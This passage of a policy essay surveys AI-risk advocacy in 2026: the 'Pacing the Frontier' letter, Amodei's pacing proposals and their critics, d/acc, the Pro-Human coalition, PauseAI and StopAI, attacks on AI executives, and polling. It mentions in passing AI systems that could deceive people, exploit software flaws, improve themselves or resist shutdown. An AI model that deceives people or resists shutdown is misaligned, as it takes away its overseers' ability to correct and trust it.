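*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, also begins with the benefits, saying that AI could help create "a dramatically better future". It then warns that automated AI research might outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It says competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

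The letter asking the US for a way to pace AI had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It had more than 1,300 by the time Fist and Khan discussed it in *Should we pace AI self improvement*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division signed it.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down, which is less than asking for a slowdown. Journalists blurred the difference, as in ABC13 Houston's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), much as they had turned the mild letter of 2015 into an alarm. This time they had more excuse, because some signatories did call for a slowdown in the comments published with the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race".

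The programmer Robert O'Callahan, who signed the letter, answered critics who saw it as advertising or as an attempt to control regulation. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), he wrote that he knew some of the other signatories and believed they were sincere. He suspected that the accusations came partly from fear, since it would be disturbing if people really believed things were this serious. His word is some evidence that the signatories he knows are sincere, but sincere people can also profit from a policy. Attributing the accusations to fear is no better an argument than calling advocates fearful.

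### Nine hours in September

The heads of rival companies backed Amodei's first essay within a day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published it at 10 a.m. and Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour later. At 12:30 p.m., Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis wrote that evening that the details needed work but "the direction is correct".

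Among the heads of the large AI companies, Mark Zuckerberg is the main opponent of a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026). In the same article, Altman says that AI progress would still be rapid under pacing, only slower than it could be. He says that safety measures have significant costs and that pacing would be "well worth this cost".

Other supporters suggested that pacing might not slow AI in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, uses the motto "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". A disaster could set AI back by years, so if the motto is right, even an accelerationist should support pacing. But advocates who promise speed will have trouble defending pacing if it turns out to delay useful things, as Altman expects it will.

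"Pacing" is a softer way to ask for slower AI, and Amodei stresses that it does not mean halting training or technical progress. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, uses the term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. In 2022 Grace suspected that the plain phrase "slowing AI" made people uncomfortable. A gentler name may have helped four competitors agree in one day, but it also let them agree before anyone had said how slow the pace should be.

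### Two complaints about Amodei

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is far more worried about AI than Amodei is, finds the optimistic openings the most frustrating part of Amodei's essays. He complains that Amodei "feels obligated" to describe AI's great potential, and that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Mowshowitz also thinks Amodei has no choice but to write this way, because Anthropic builds frontier AI to set an example, which makes sense only if careful work can reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

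Amodei calls this strategy the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and those companies often then take an interest in the practice. Mowshowitz likes the method but doubts that it justifies a race. He considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that a company can set an example without being in the lead, as Amodei admits.

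Mowshowitz's complaint shows that Amodei's opening commits him to a position on whether to stop AI development. A reader who accepts that AI will cure diseases, and that careful companies can make it safe, has already accepted most of the case against stopping. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. His reply to the anti-technology charge therefore works well for advocates of pacing but poorly for anyone who thinks pacing is not enough.

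In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, a scholar of media and politics, accepts that Amodei means what he says but doesn't think AI companies should regulate themselves. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose severe fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before Enron collapsed.

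Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He had seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators have the same skills as the employees around them but earn a fifth as much, he expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic eventually. In his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf prefers strict liability rules. He argues that AI companies would slow themselves down if they had to pay when their products hacked websites.

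Amodei answers some of this in his sequel. He wants the law to require evaluators at every frontier company, and says that complying with an AI law should not protect a company from lawsuits, though he thinks liability alone is not enough to ensure safety. So he and Karpf both want enforceable rules, but they disagree about how much the companies should shape them.

Anthropic's conduct before there is a law is a better test of Amodei's sincerity, and the results are mixed. The company let METR's evaluators in in October, and in November METR published its finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. The finding is alarming, but it also supports Amodei's case for pacing, so it is only weak evidence that METR would publish something that hurt the company.

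Karpf had said that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling shares to the public, and Anthropic sold them in November. Less than two weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems.

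Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help improve its successors. The Straits Times pointed out that he recommends 60 to 90 days. Staff can keep using the previous model while they wait, so research is delayed by less than the length of the wait. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new model arrives every 120 days and lets researchers work 25 per cent faster than the last one did. Waiting 14 days would then set research back by about 3 days per model, and waiting 60 to 90 days would set it back by 12 to 18. The shorter wait would barely slow research, but it would give staff two weeks to find out what is wrong with a model before it helps to build another.

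David Sacks had dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government, and Anthropic has now slowed down a little. It has given up some time, which an advertising campaign would not require, but too little to show what it would do if caution threatened its lead.

### Why not in 2023?

Amodei also separates himself from earlier advocates by saying that a slowdown "made little sense" when people proposed it in 2023. He asks what anyone would have done with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant extent, so studying them to prevent these problems would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". But he thinks researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

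Some of the people who kept quiet about slowing AI before 2023 had given the same reason. It is a good reason to prefer a later pause for laboratory work, but not to put off developing the inspections and agreements that a pause would need. In July 2026 Amodei and the other signatories said the world still lacked such tools.

Others in the industry reached Amodei's conclusion without his optimism. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote before Amodei's essay that no laboratory had solved the safety problems well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Pachocki hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies agreed on shared safety standards. He doesn't mention cures or abundance in this passage, and he may not have needed to, since the chief scientist of a company racing to build AI is hard to portray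 as anti-technology.

### One exception

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares go far beyond pacing. They argue that building artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop the attempt everywhere. They do not want to stop other technology. Grace makes the same point by comparing dangerous AI to radioactive toothpaste, which a person can refuse while still brushing their teeth.

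This reply assumes that superintelligence differs from other inventions in a way that justifies treating it differently. Yudkowsky argues that people usually learn to make a technology safe by surviving its failures, and that nobody would survive a failure of superintelligence. But anyone who opposes a technology can claim to be making an exception, including someone who owns the latest phone and opposes vaccines.

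A listener can check whether an advocate's reason for treating AI as an exception still picks out only a few technologies when it is stated without mentioning AI. "Its first serious failure could kill everyone" excludes cars, medicines and nuclear power stations. It includes some engineered plagues and the self-copying machines that Yudkowsky worried about in the 1990s, so superintelligence is one of a few exceptions and not quite the only exception. "We do not fully understand the consequences" would apply to almost every invention, so an advocate who relies on it should expect people to doubt that AI is an exception.

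An advocate's record on other technologies is harder to fake. In 2008 Yudkowsky was still arguing that slow drug approval caused many more casualties than it prevented. He had no obvious reason to invent this view as cover for a campaign against AI many years later. An advocate who has never defended an unpopular technology may be just as sincere but has less evidence of it.

Some advocates also say what would end their objection to building smarter-than-human AI. In a 2024 report quoted in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls it "tragic" if humanity never builds such systems. The institute wants people to build them, "but only once we know how to do so safely". This is good evidence that its leaders don't oppose technology as such, but it is a vague condition for lifting a ban because it doesn't identify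 who would decide or what would convince them. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence is somewhat more specific. Its signatories want a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it.

Yudkowsky's exception looks principled by these tests, but he could still be wrong about which technologies belong on the list, and his forecasts give critics some reason to doubt him. In the same Truthdig article, the philosopher Émile Torres recalls that in 1996 Yudkowsky predicted a singularity in 2021, and that he later expected his own institute to build a superintelligence "probably around 2008 or 2010". These failed predictions are a good reason to distrust his dates, but a weaker reason to distrust his views on what a superintelligence would do, particularly as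 he made some of these predictions when he was looking forward to one.

Amodei and Yudkowsky disagree about whether developers can learn enough from failures that people survive. Amodei treats the swarm of agents as such a failure, a warning that did little damage and taught the whole industry something. Yudkowsky expects lessons from weaker systems to fail when a system becomes much more capable than the people who test it. If Amodei is right, superintelligence resembles other dangerous technologies closely enough for companies to proceed with care, and the case for treating it as an exception is much weaker.

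### Faster shields

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, looked for a position between accelerating everything and stopping AI. In his November 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto, he agreed that technology had done enormous good. But he thought AI was different, because it might replace humans as the most capable beings on Earth. He proposed d/acc, in which the "d" stands mainly for defence, though he also linked it to decentralisation and democracy.

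Buterin asks whether an invention makes it easier to protect people or to attack them. He argues that places where defence is easy tend to be freer, and gives mountainous Switzerland as an example. He therefore wants society to speed up inventions that help defenders without giving anyone central control. His view is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but he is more suspicious of governments. Advocates who share it can answer the anti-technology charge with a long list of things to build.

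The objection is that a policy of speeding things up may not stop anything. The table applies Buterin's question to several technologies.

| Technology | Who gains more | What d/acc suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Air filters that remove viruses | Defenders | Build faster |
| Mathematical proofs that software is secure | Defenders | Build faster |
| Methods for making a virus more contagious | Mostly attackers | Do not speed up |
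| General-purpose AI models | Both | Unclear |

The last row is the problem, because AI that helps attackers can also help defenders. Dawn Song, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, wrote in a comment on the July letter that her tests showed AI agents could find and exploit real software flaws. Defenders need to find the same flaws to fix them. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious AI. Someone who wants to build the most powerful model as fast as possible can therefore call it defensive, and a company with a product to sell has a financial reason to do so.

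Even a clearly defensive invention may arrive too late. If attackers' tools improve faster than filters and secure software, speeding up the defences narrows the gap but doesn't close it. An advocate then has to slow something down, and d/acc by itself provides no way to do that.

Buterin addressed this in a second essay, *d/acc: one year later*, in January 2025. He first suggested legal liability for people who use, deploy or develop AI. If that was not enough, he described a worldwide "soft pause" on industrial-scale hardware, which could cut the available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment. Large AI chips would need new approval every week from several international bodies. Each approval would cover all the chips or none, so nobody could use the system to shut down only a rival's chips.

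So d/acc can rule out a great deal, but only with this addition. Buterin's proposal is also evidence against the idea that love of technology keeps people from considering limits on hardware. He called himself a techno-optimist in the title of his first essay, and in the second he considered a deeper cut in computing power than most critics of AI had proposed. He considered it as a last resort, and more than two years after the United States began restricting chips for other reasons.

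### Who stays in charge

Other advocates shift the debate from how much technology people should have to who controls it. The Future of Life Institute has campaigned for "pro-human" AI through unusual alliances. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), its executive director, Anthony Aguirre, argued that developers should not combine high autonomy, broad generality and great intelligence in one system. He wanted them to build powerful tools that people can control and that lack at least one of these traits.

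Aguirre's distinction is more useful than arguing about who loves technology, because it gives people a way to decide which AI to build. A tool for finding new drugs and an agent that runs a company without supervision are both advanced AI, so an attitude to "technology" doesn't settle which to build. Aguirre also proposed limits on computing power to enforce the distinction, so his friendly wording doesn't have to mean he is asking for little.

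The phrase "pro-human" implies that opponents are against humans. A few of them do welcome AI successors, but most expect AI to help people, and they could fairly complain that the phrase misrepresents them just as "Luddite" misrepresents advocates. Human control is also too vague by itself to make AI safe for everyone, since a dictator with a perfectly obedient AI would be a human in control. To exclude that, an advocate has to say which humans should have control and what limits should apply to them.

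Even these groups still reassure people that they like technology. The 2025 statement on superintelligence began with the health and prosperity that AI tools might bring. PauseAI is a campaign founded in the Netherlands in 2023 to stop the training of the most powerful AI systems. When it addressed the question of whether its members are simply scared of new technology, it said that most of them consider themselves techno-optimists and that many had been excited about AI before they came to fear it. It has also said that it does not want to ban all AI, only to halt work on the most powerful general systems. This repeats the "one exception" reply and adds the advocates' own histories as evidence.

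### Too fond of utopia

Some critics see those biographies as the problem. In *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024), Torres and Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, argue that seven movements share members, money and a vision of a technological utopia, and that they inherited ideas from twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for these movements, which include transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres and Gebru place the people racing to build AGI and many of the people warning about it in the same tradition. They would rather have engineers build systems for defined tasks, which others can test properly.

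The critics are right about much of the history, since many early advocates came from the Extropians' mailing list. But a shared origin doesn't show that the warnings are false. Torres, one of the critics, agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

Torres disagrees with them about what should happen if people could control superintelligence. In Truthdig, Torres accuses the two of hiding from readers that they want it eventually, and that they include in "humanity" the posthumans who might replace our species. By that definition, *Homo sapiens* could die out without humanity going extinct. Torres quotes Yudkowsky as telling the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram that he does not mind a better organism replacing him, but "I'm concerned that the organism won't be better".

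Yudkowsky also said that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and enjoy life, but he insisted that people do not face this choice. In another conversation he wondered whether it would be ethical to have ordinary human children once transhuman ones were possible, though he saw a case for letting living people refuse upgrades to their brains. These remarks support Torres's claim that Yudkowsky does not regard the survival of our present species as the final goal. They do not show that he wants to remove living people against their will. He has also spent his career trying to keep people from dying, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that he "doesn't care" whether they die now.

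Torres wants a permanent ban, partly on the grounds that nobody could keep control of a system that constantly rewrites itself. Torres quotes the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who compares the search for lasting AI safety to the search for a perpetual motion machine. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but no known law rules out a safe superintelligence, so the comparison doesn't show that lasting safety is impossible. Still, if Yampolskiy is right, the ban Yudkowsky wants, which would last until people know how to build superintelligence safely, would never end and would have the same effect as the one Torres wants.

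Gebru's criticism applies to the letter asking for a six-month pause as well as to Yudkowsky's distant future. In March 2023 she and three of her co-authors on a well-known paper about the risks of language models objected to the letter's talk of a "flourishing" future, and warned against distraction by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted regulators to deal with harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers. The signatories had included the hopeful language partly to show that they were not against AI, but Gebru and her colleagues took it as a sign that the signatories believed the industry's advertising.

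A statement that reassures one critic can therefore alarm another. The institute's 2024 remark that it would be tragic never to build smarter-than-human systems is the best evidence that its leaders are not Luddites, but Torres uses it as evidence that they are dangerous utopians. Torres also calls it dishonest to leave such views out of a book for the general public.

How bad this bind is depends on which technology the advocate praises. Praise for vaccines or solar panels would satisfy someone who suspects the advocate of opposing progress in general, and would give Torres nothing to object to. Amodei's hopes for medicine are safer than hopes for uploaded minds, but he expects the cures to come from extremely powerful AI, a promise Gebru distrusts. An advocate who hopes for a posthuman future can't avoid the bind by praising safer technologies, and will do better to state that hope openly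 than to let a critic find it in a footnote.

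## How do advocates deal with allies and extremists who reject technology more broadly?

When AI risk advocates promised in 2015 not to slow AI research, they wanted the goodwill of AI researchers. By 2026 many advocates wanted new laws, which require votes, but few voters shared their main worry, existential risk. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety. The public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships.

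People with those other concerns could give advocates the numbers they lack. But some of them dislike far more technology than AI risk advocates do, and critics can cite such allies as evidence that the advocates are anti-technology. Goffman's account of stigma by association would predict that advocates avoid these allies. Some do, but the Future of Life Institute has sought them out.

### What the possible allies want

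Opponents of data centres mostly object to their local effects, such as higher electricity prices and the use of scarce water. *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) reports that in June 2026 fourteen American states were considering a moratorium on new data centres while they studied these effects. A moratorium also limits where companies can run AI chips, but it is a crude hardware restraint because a company can build in another state or country, and residents who win cheaper power or a different site may have no further reason to object. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez tied the local issue to AI regulation in a bill that would ban construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*.

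Unions and artists want bargaining power, copyright protection and a say in how employers use AI. Religious and populist conservatives worry about children, families and human dignity. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, accuses Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person and our families". Many of the first AI risk advocates were transhumanists, so allying with Toscano means working with someone who objects to what they once hoped for and some still want.

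Digital rights groups distrust the companies that warn about AI. On 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, Evan Greer, the director of Fight for the Future, responded in *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*. Greer said that people can't trust "these self-interested billionaires" but should believe their warnings that the technology is dangerous. Greer also said that unregulated AI threatens human rights "if not humanity itself", and wanted independent experts and the communities most affected to help write strict regulation that would not undermine open-source models or entrench the largest companies. The condition about open-source models conflicts with Plan A.

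Distrust of AI companies can also lead people to dismiss warnings about superintelligence. *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI* (Maréchal, 2026), published three days after Greer's statement, treats talk of imminent superintelligence as Silicon Valley hype that rests on strange beliefs. Greer and Maréchal could probably support many of the same rules for AI companies, but someone who thinks superintelligence is a sales pitch has little reason to support banning it.

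### People who accept the name

Some writers have responded to being called Luddites by adopting the name. Brookings' *We should all be Luddites* (2025) describes the original Luddites as skilled workers who feared the machines' social and economic effects and the people who controlled them, rather than the machines themselves. It argues that to be a Luddite today is to "refuse the fatalism of techno-inevitability" and demand that technology serve the many. Its history of the movement fits the Midland knitters better than the Yorkshire croppers.

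The essay's proposals concern how people use AI, and include rules on how employers may monitor workers and where AI may replace human decision-makers, as well as protections for workers in the industries it disrupts. The essay doesn't discuss extinction. It calls the promised growth in productivity "as yet unfounded" and urges journalists not to repeat the industry's hype. A sceptical journalist could apply that advice to warnings about superintelligence too.

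Accepting the anti-technology label makes it less hurtful as an insult, and suits someone whose complaint is about power and work. It would do more harm to an AI risk advocate, because many listeners would discount a warning from someone who seemed to oppose every invention.

### The "pro-human" coalition

In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious and community leaders met in a hotel in New Orleans. The Future of Life Institute kept the meeting so secret that guests didn't know who else was coming. The Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), an extract from a report in *The Verge*, describes church leaders and conservative academics sitting next to union representatives.

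The result was *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which the institute released on 4 March. By December more than 900 people and 313 organisations had signed it. The signatories include Yoshua Bengio; Steve Bannon, a former strategist for President Trump; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), also lists the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers.

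The declaration has 33 principles under five headings:

- Human control. Governments should prohibit superintelligence on the same conditions as in the institute's 2025 statement. Powerful systems need an off-switch, and developers should not build systems that improve themselves or resist shutdown.
- Concentrated power. There should be no AI monopolies and no bailouts, and the benefits should reach everyone.
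- Human experience. Companies should test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for effects such as suicidal thoughts, and should label AI-generated content.
- Liberty. AI systems should have no legal personhood, and people should control their own data.
- Accountability. Developers should be liable for defects, and some executives should face criminal penalties, for example if their systems cause catastrophic harm.

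Only seven of the 33 principles concern human control. A legislature could satisfy most of the coalition by passing the rules on children, labels and liability, without addressing the race to superintelligence. But the institute persuaded unions and evangelical leaders to endorse a conditional ban, one of the most restrictive policies an AI risk advocate can ask for. The signatories did not choose a way to enforce the ban, and none of the principles mentions chips or data centres, although many of the coalition's potential supporters were already fighting data centres near their homes.

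The wording hides some disagreements. A socialist and a populist conservative can both agree that everyone should share in the benefits of AI, even if they would disagree about taxes. The technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, published a supplement that supported the "spirit" of the principles but called for workers to be at the centre of AI policy. It also rejected the idea that AI adoption is inevitable, and said that AI "does not supersede" the knowledge and hands-on experience that many jobs need. AI risk advocates expect AI to soon outdo people at nearly all of those jobs. The two groups want some of the same laws for nearly opposite reasons, though this may not matter until they have to decide which law to pursue first.

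Sanders and Bannon spoke at the institute's Pro-Human Assembly in Washington on 15 September. The other participants included actors, clergy and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). Sanders had already said that "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes this as siding with the "doomers".

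Allies from the left and right have found it harder to work together every day than to share a stage. Humans First, a campaign against the power of AI companies, gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall in March 2026. Participants included Joe Allen, an associate of Bannon's, and Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser who had become known in the left-wing climate group Sunrise Movement. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that the collaboration ended a month later. Spitfire News describes a Humans First event where three organisers with left-wing backgrounds spoke to a mostly liberal audience while Allen sat in a back corner.

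### Is the company worth keeping?

Ben Cumming, the Future of Life Institute's head of communications, presents the coalition's political mix as its main asset. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI is "the only issue" on which Bannon, Nader, Beck and Sanders are fighting for the same thing. The mix also protects members from the charge of partisanship, because neither party can easily dismiss the coalition as the other's project. PauseAI argues more generally for mass politics, citing nuclear weapons and climate change as dangers on which expert agreement was not enough. It concludes that governments act only when an organised public makes them.

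The older argument against such alliances, a fear Steven Byrnes and Scott Alexander shared, was that AI researchers would come to see safety advocates as enemies. That argument is much weaker now that more than a thousand employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI down. The bigger problem now is that a coalition that grows by adding concerns may use its influence on the most popular ones.

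The alliance has also given critics new material. Greenfield (2026), in *AI and the Anti-AI Movement are Threats*, concedes there are good reasons to worry about AI, then mocks Sanders as an 84-year-old socialist who once had no apps on his phone. This anti-technology charge would have been harder to make against Bengio. But Greenfield spends more of his attack on the Future of Life Institute's contacts with Chinese researchers. Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* instead accuses effective altruists of building a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the Right. The institute did choose the guests and organise the meeting, and the secrecy invited suspicion. However, the AFL-CIO has its own members and published its own reservations, which front groups seldom do.

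Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, told Goldman (*Pause AI and Stop AI*, 2026) that the group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging to avoid association with extreme views. Her critics within the protest movement thought she was too cautious. Two activists, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, wanted to break the law in protest, and Elmore says, "I kicked them out." They founded StopAI in 2024.

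### Protest, disobedience and violence

Civil disobedience means breaking a law openly and without violence, usually expecting to be arrested. The table shows what PauseAI and StopAI each allow and rule out.

| Conduct | Example | PauseAI | StopAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful protest | A demonstration on Capitol Hill | Organises it | Organises it |
| Civil disobedience | Blocking the doors of OpenAI | Forbids it | Has practised it |
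| Violence | An arson attack | Forbids it | Forbids it |

How much technology a person rejects does not determine how they act on that view. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, points to a group called Anti-Tech Revolution that wants to dismantle the whole technological system by legal and nonviolent means. Someone who fears only AI may still turn to violence.

In November 2025, Kirchner allegedly assaulted another StopAI leader during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence. He then disappeared. Callers told police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI's offices, and the company told its staff to shelter in place. StopAI warned the AI companies and the public that he might be dangerous. It says it removed both founders from the group that year. Kirchner was still missing when Goldman wrote in April 2026.

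On 10 April 2026, according to federal charges, a 20-year-old man tried to set fire to Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then to OpenAI's headquarters. Nobody was hurt. Investigators found writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. Four days earlier, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who supported a data centre project, and left a note that read "No Data Centers".

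Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, wrote in June that anti-technology violence was accelerating. Her recent examples were these two attacks and a foiled plot against an event at the White House, in which one suspect had been in touch with a group whose complaints included data centres' use of water. Only one of the three involved fear of an AI catastrophe. *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (Abrams, 2026) also cites the Zizians, a cult-like group linked to six deaths whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. But the dead included a landlord and a border patrol agent, so the case is weak evidence about attacks on AI developers. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) found "no clear trend" that April, which fits so few cases better than Abrams's claim of acceleration.

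### Doom or inevitability?

Researchers disagree about which kind of talk pushes people towards violence. Abrams blames apocalyptic language, including that of Altman, Musk and Peter Thiel. She argues that people who believe the end is near accept more risk and feel released from ordinary ethical rules, and she compares this with the Islamic State's use of prophecy. She cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. That figure weakens her argument, because almost none of those roughly 100 million adults attack anyone.

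Yannick Veilleux-Lepage studies political violence at the Royal Military College of Canada. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal published at West Point, he argues that grievances about technology have tended to turn violent when people saw real harm and thought they had no legitimate way to seek redress. AI makes this more likely because it changes society faster than laws and institutions can respond, and because it often causes harm that no identifiable person chose. A worker who loses a job to an automated system, for example, may find nobody who chose to dismiss them, and may direct their anger at a visible executive, councillor or building.

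Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the concern that describing AI adoption as both inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. On this view, telling people that AI is inevitable is itself dangerous, because frightened people who believe nothing lawful can change the outcome have less reason to stay within the law.

Veilleux-Lepage presents his account as a theory and does not test it against a representative set of cases. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have such grievances while fewer than a handful of alleged attackers have acted on them. He also warns against treating scepticism about AI as a sign of extremism, because doing so would confirm people's belief that nobody will listen. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), also by Abrams, cites a study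 that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. This association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and most people who tell a pollster that violence may be justified never commit any.

The two explanations are compatible. A person may become desperate by believing both that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can stop it by lawful means. An advocate who believes AI will kill everyone can't honestly stop saying so, but can show people what they might do about it. An AI company that calls the AI race unstoppable reinforces the belief that lawful means won't work, even if its executives never mention extinction.

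### Does distancing work?

PauseAI, StopAI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack on Altman's home. The suspect had joined PauseAI's public chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) reports that none of the messages explicitly called for violence, that moderators had warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he had no role in the group. PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group usually does after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realised investigators might need them.

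StopAI said the same man had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He stopped posting after someone told him it would. According to KRDO, he also discussed killing technology executives in an online exchange with podcast hosts.

Both groups argue that peaceful movements prevent violence by giving frightened people something else to do. This fits Veilleux-Lepage's theory, but the suspect had found two such movements and allegedly attacked anyway. The claim is plausible but unproven, because nobody can count the people whom a march or a petition kept from violence.

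Distancing has had drawbacks. Elmore was travelling to a peaceful demonstration in Washington when the attack happened, and had to spend part of that week answering questions about a man she didn't know. Expelling StopAI's founders kept PauseAI from being associated with their arrests, but it also meant they no longer answered to a group that demanded restraint.

Some opponents ignored the distinction. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) blames the violence on "the AI doomers" as a group. Others acknowledged the distinction but made a different accusation. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised both groups, told Goldman that Elmore is "never advocating violence", but still held people who predict extinction responsible for radicalising "young, anxious followers". Advocates can't answer that charge by condemning violence, because the charge is about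 their warnings of extinction.

OpenAI, the company under attack, was more careful than many commentators. It called robust debate part of a healthy democracy and said there was no place for violence on either side. Mauro Lubrano, who wrote a book on anti-technology extremism, told Goldman that groups seeking regulation or a pause are clearly different from those that want to destroy technology by force. Clear rules against violence helped groups seeking regulation or a pause defend that distinction in public, though hostile critics remained unconvinced.

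The authorities have sometimes blurred that distinction too. According to Abrams, American law enforcement agencies have begun to monitor local opposition to data centres as a possible national security threat. Residents who object to one near their homes may attract suspicion because of attacks by strangers, and they have no organisation like PauseAI to publish a statement for them.

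## Has the label changed what voters and lawmakers support?

AI risk advocates have expelled activists, chosen gentler words and opened their essays with cures for disease, partly because they expected to lose support if they looked hostile to technology. Proposals to slow AI poll well in the United States, which suggests that restraint itself doesn't put people off there. It is harder to tell whether the anti-technology label reduces support for such proposals, because polls can't measure what people would have thought if nobody had used it.

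### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) shows that most Americans already thought AI was moving too fast in February, well before the alarms of September 2026. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports a similar result from an AP-NORC poll in late September. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers regulation. None of the three pollsters campaigns on AI.

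Polls on stricter measures come mostly from organisations with a stake in the results. The Future of Life Institute commissioned *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) from Bryson Gillette, a communications firm that ran its own survey a year later. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes the later survey. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, ran a poll on the ban proposed by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, which the progressive news site Common Dreams reported.

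| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | 5,119 adults | "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing..." | 63% too quickly, 2% too slowly |
| AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 2,140 adults | The speed of AI development in the US | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | 1,320 adults | How much the government has done to regulate AI | 68% too little, 8% too much |
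| Bryson Gillette, September–October 2025 | 2,000 adults | An immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
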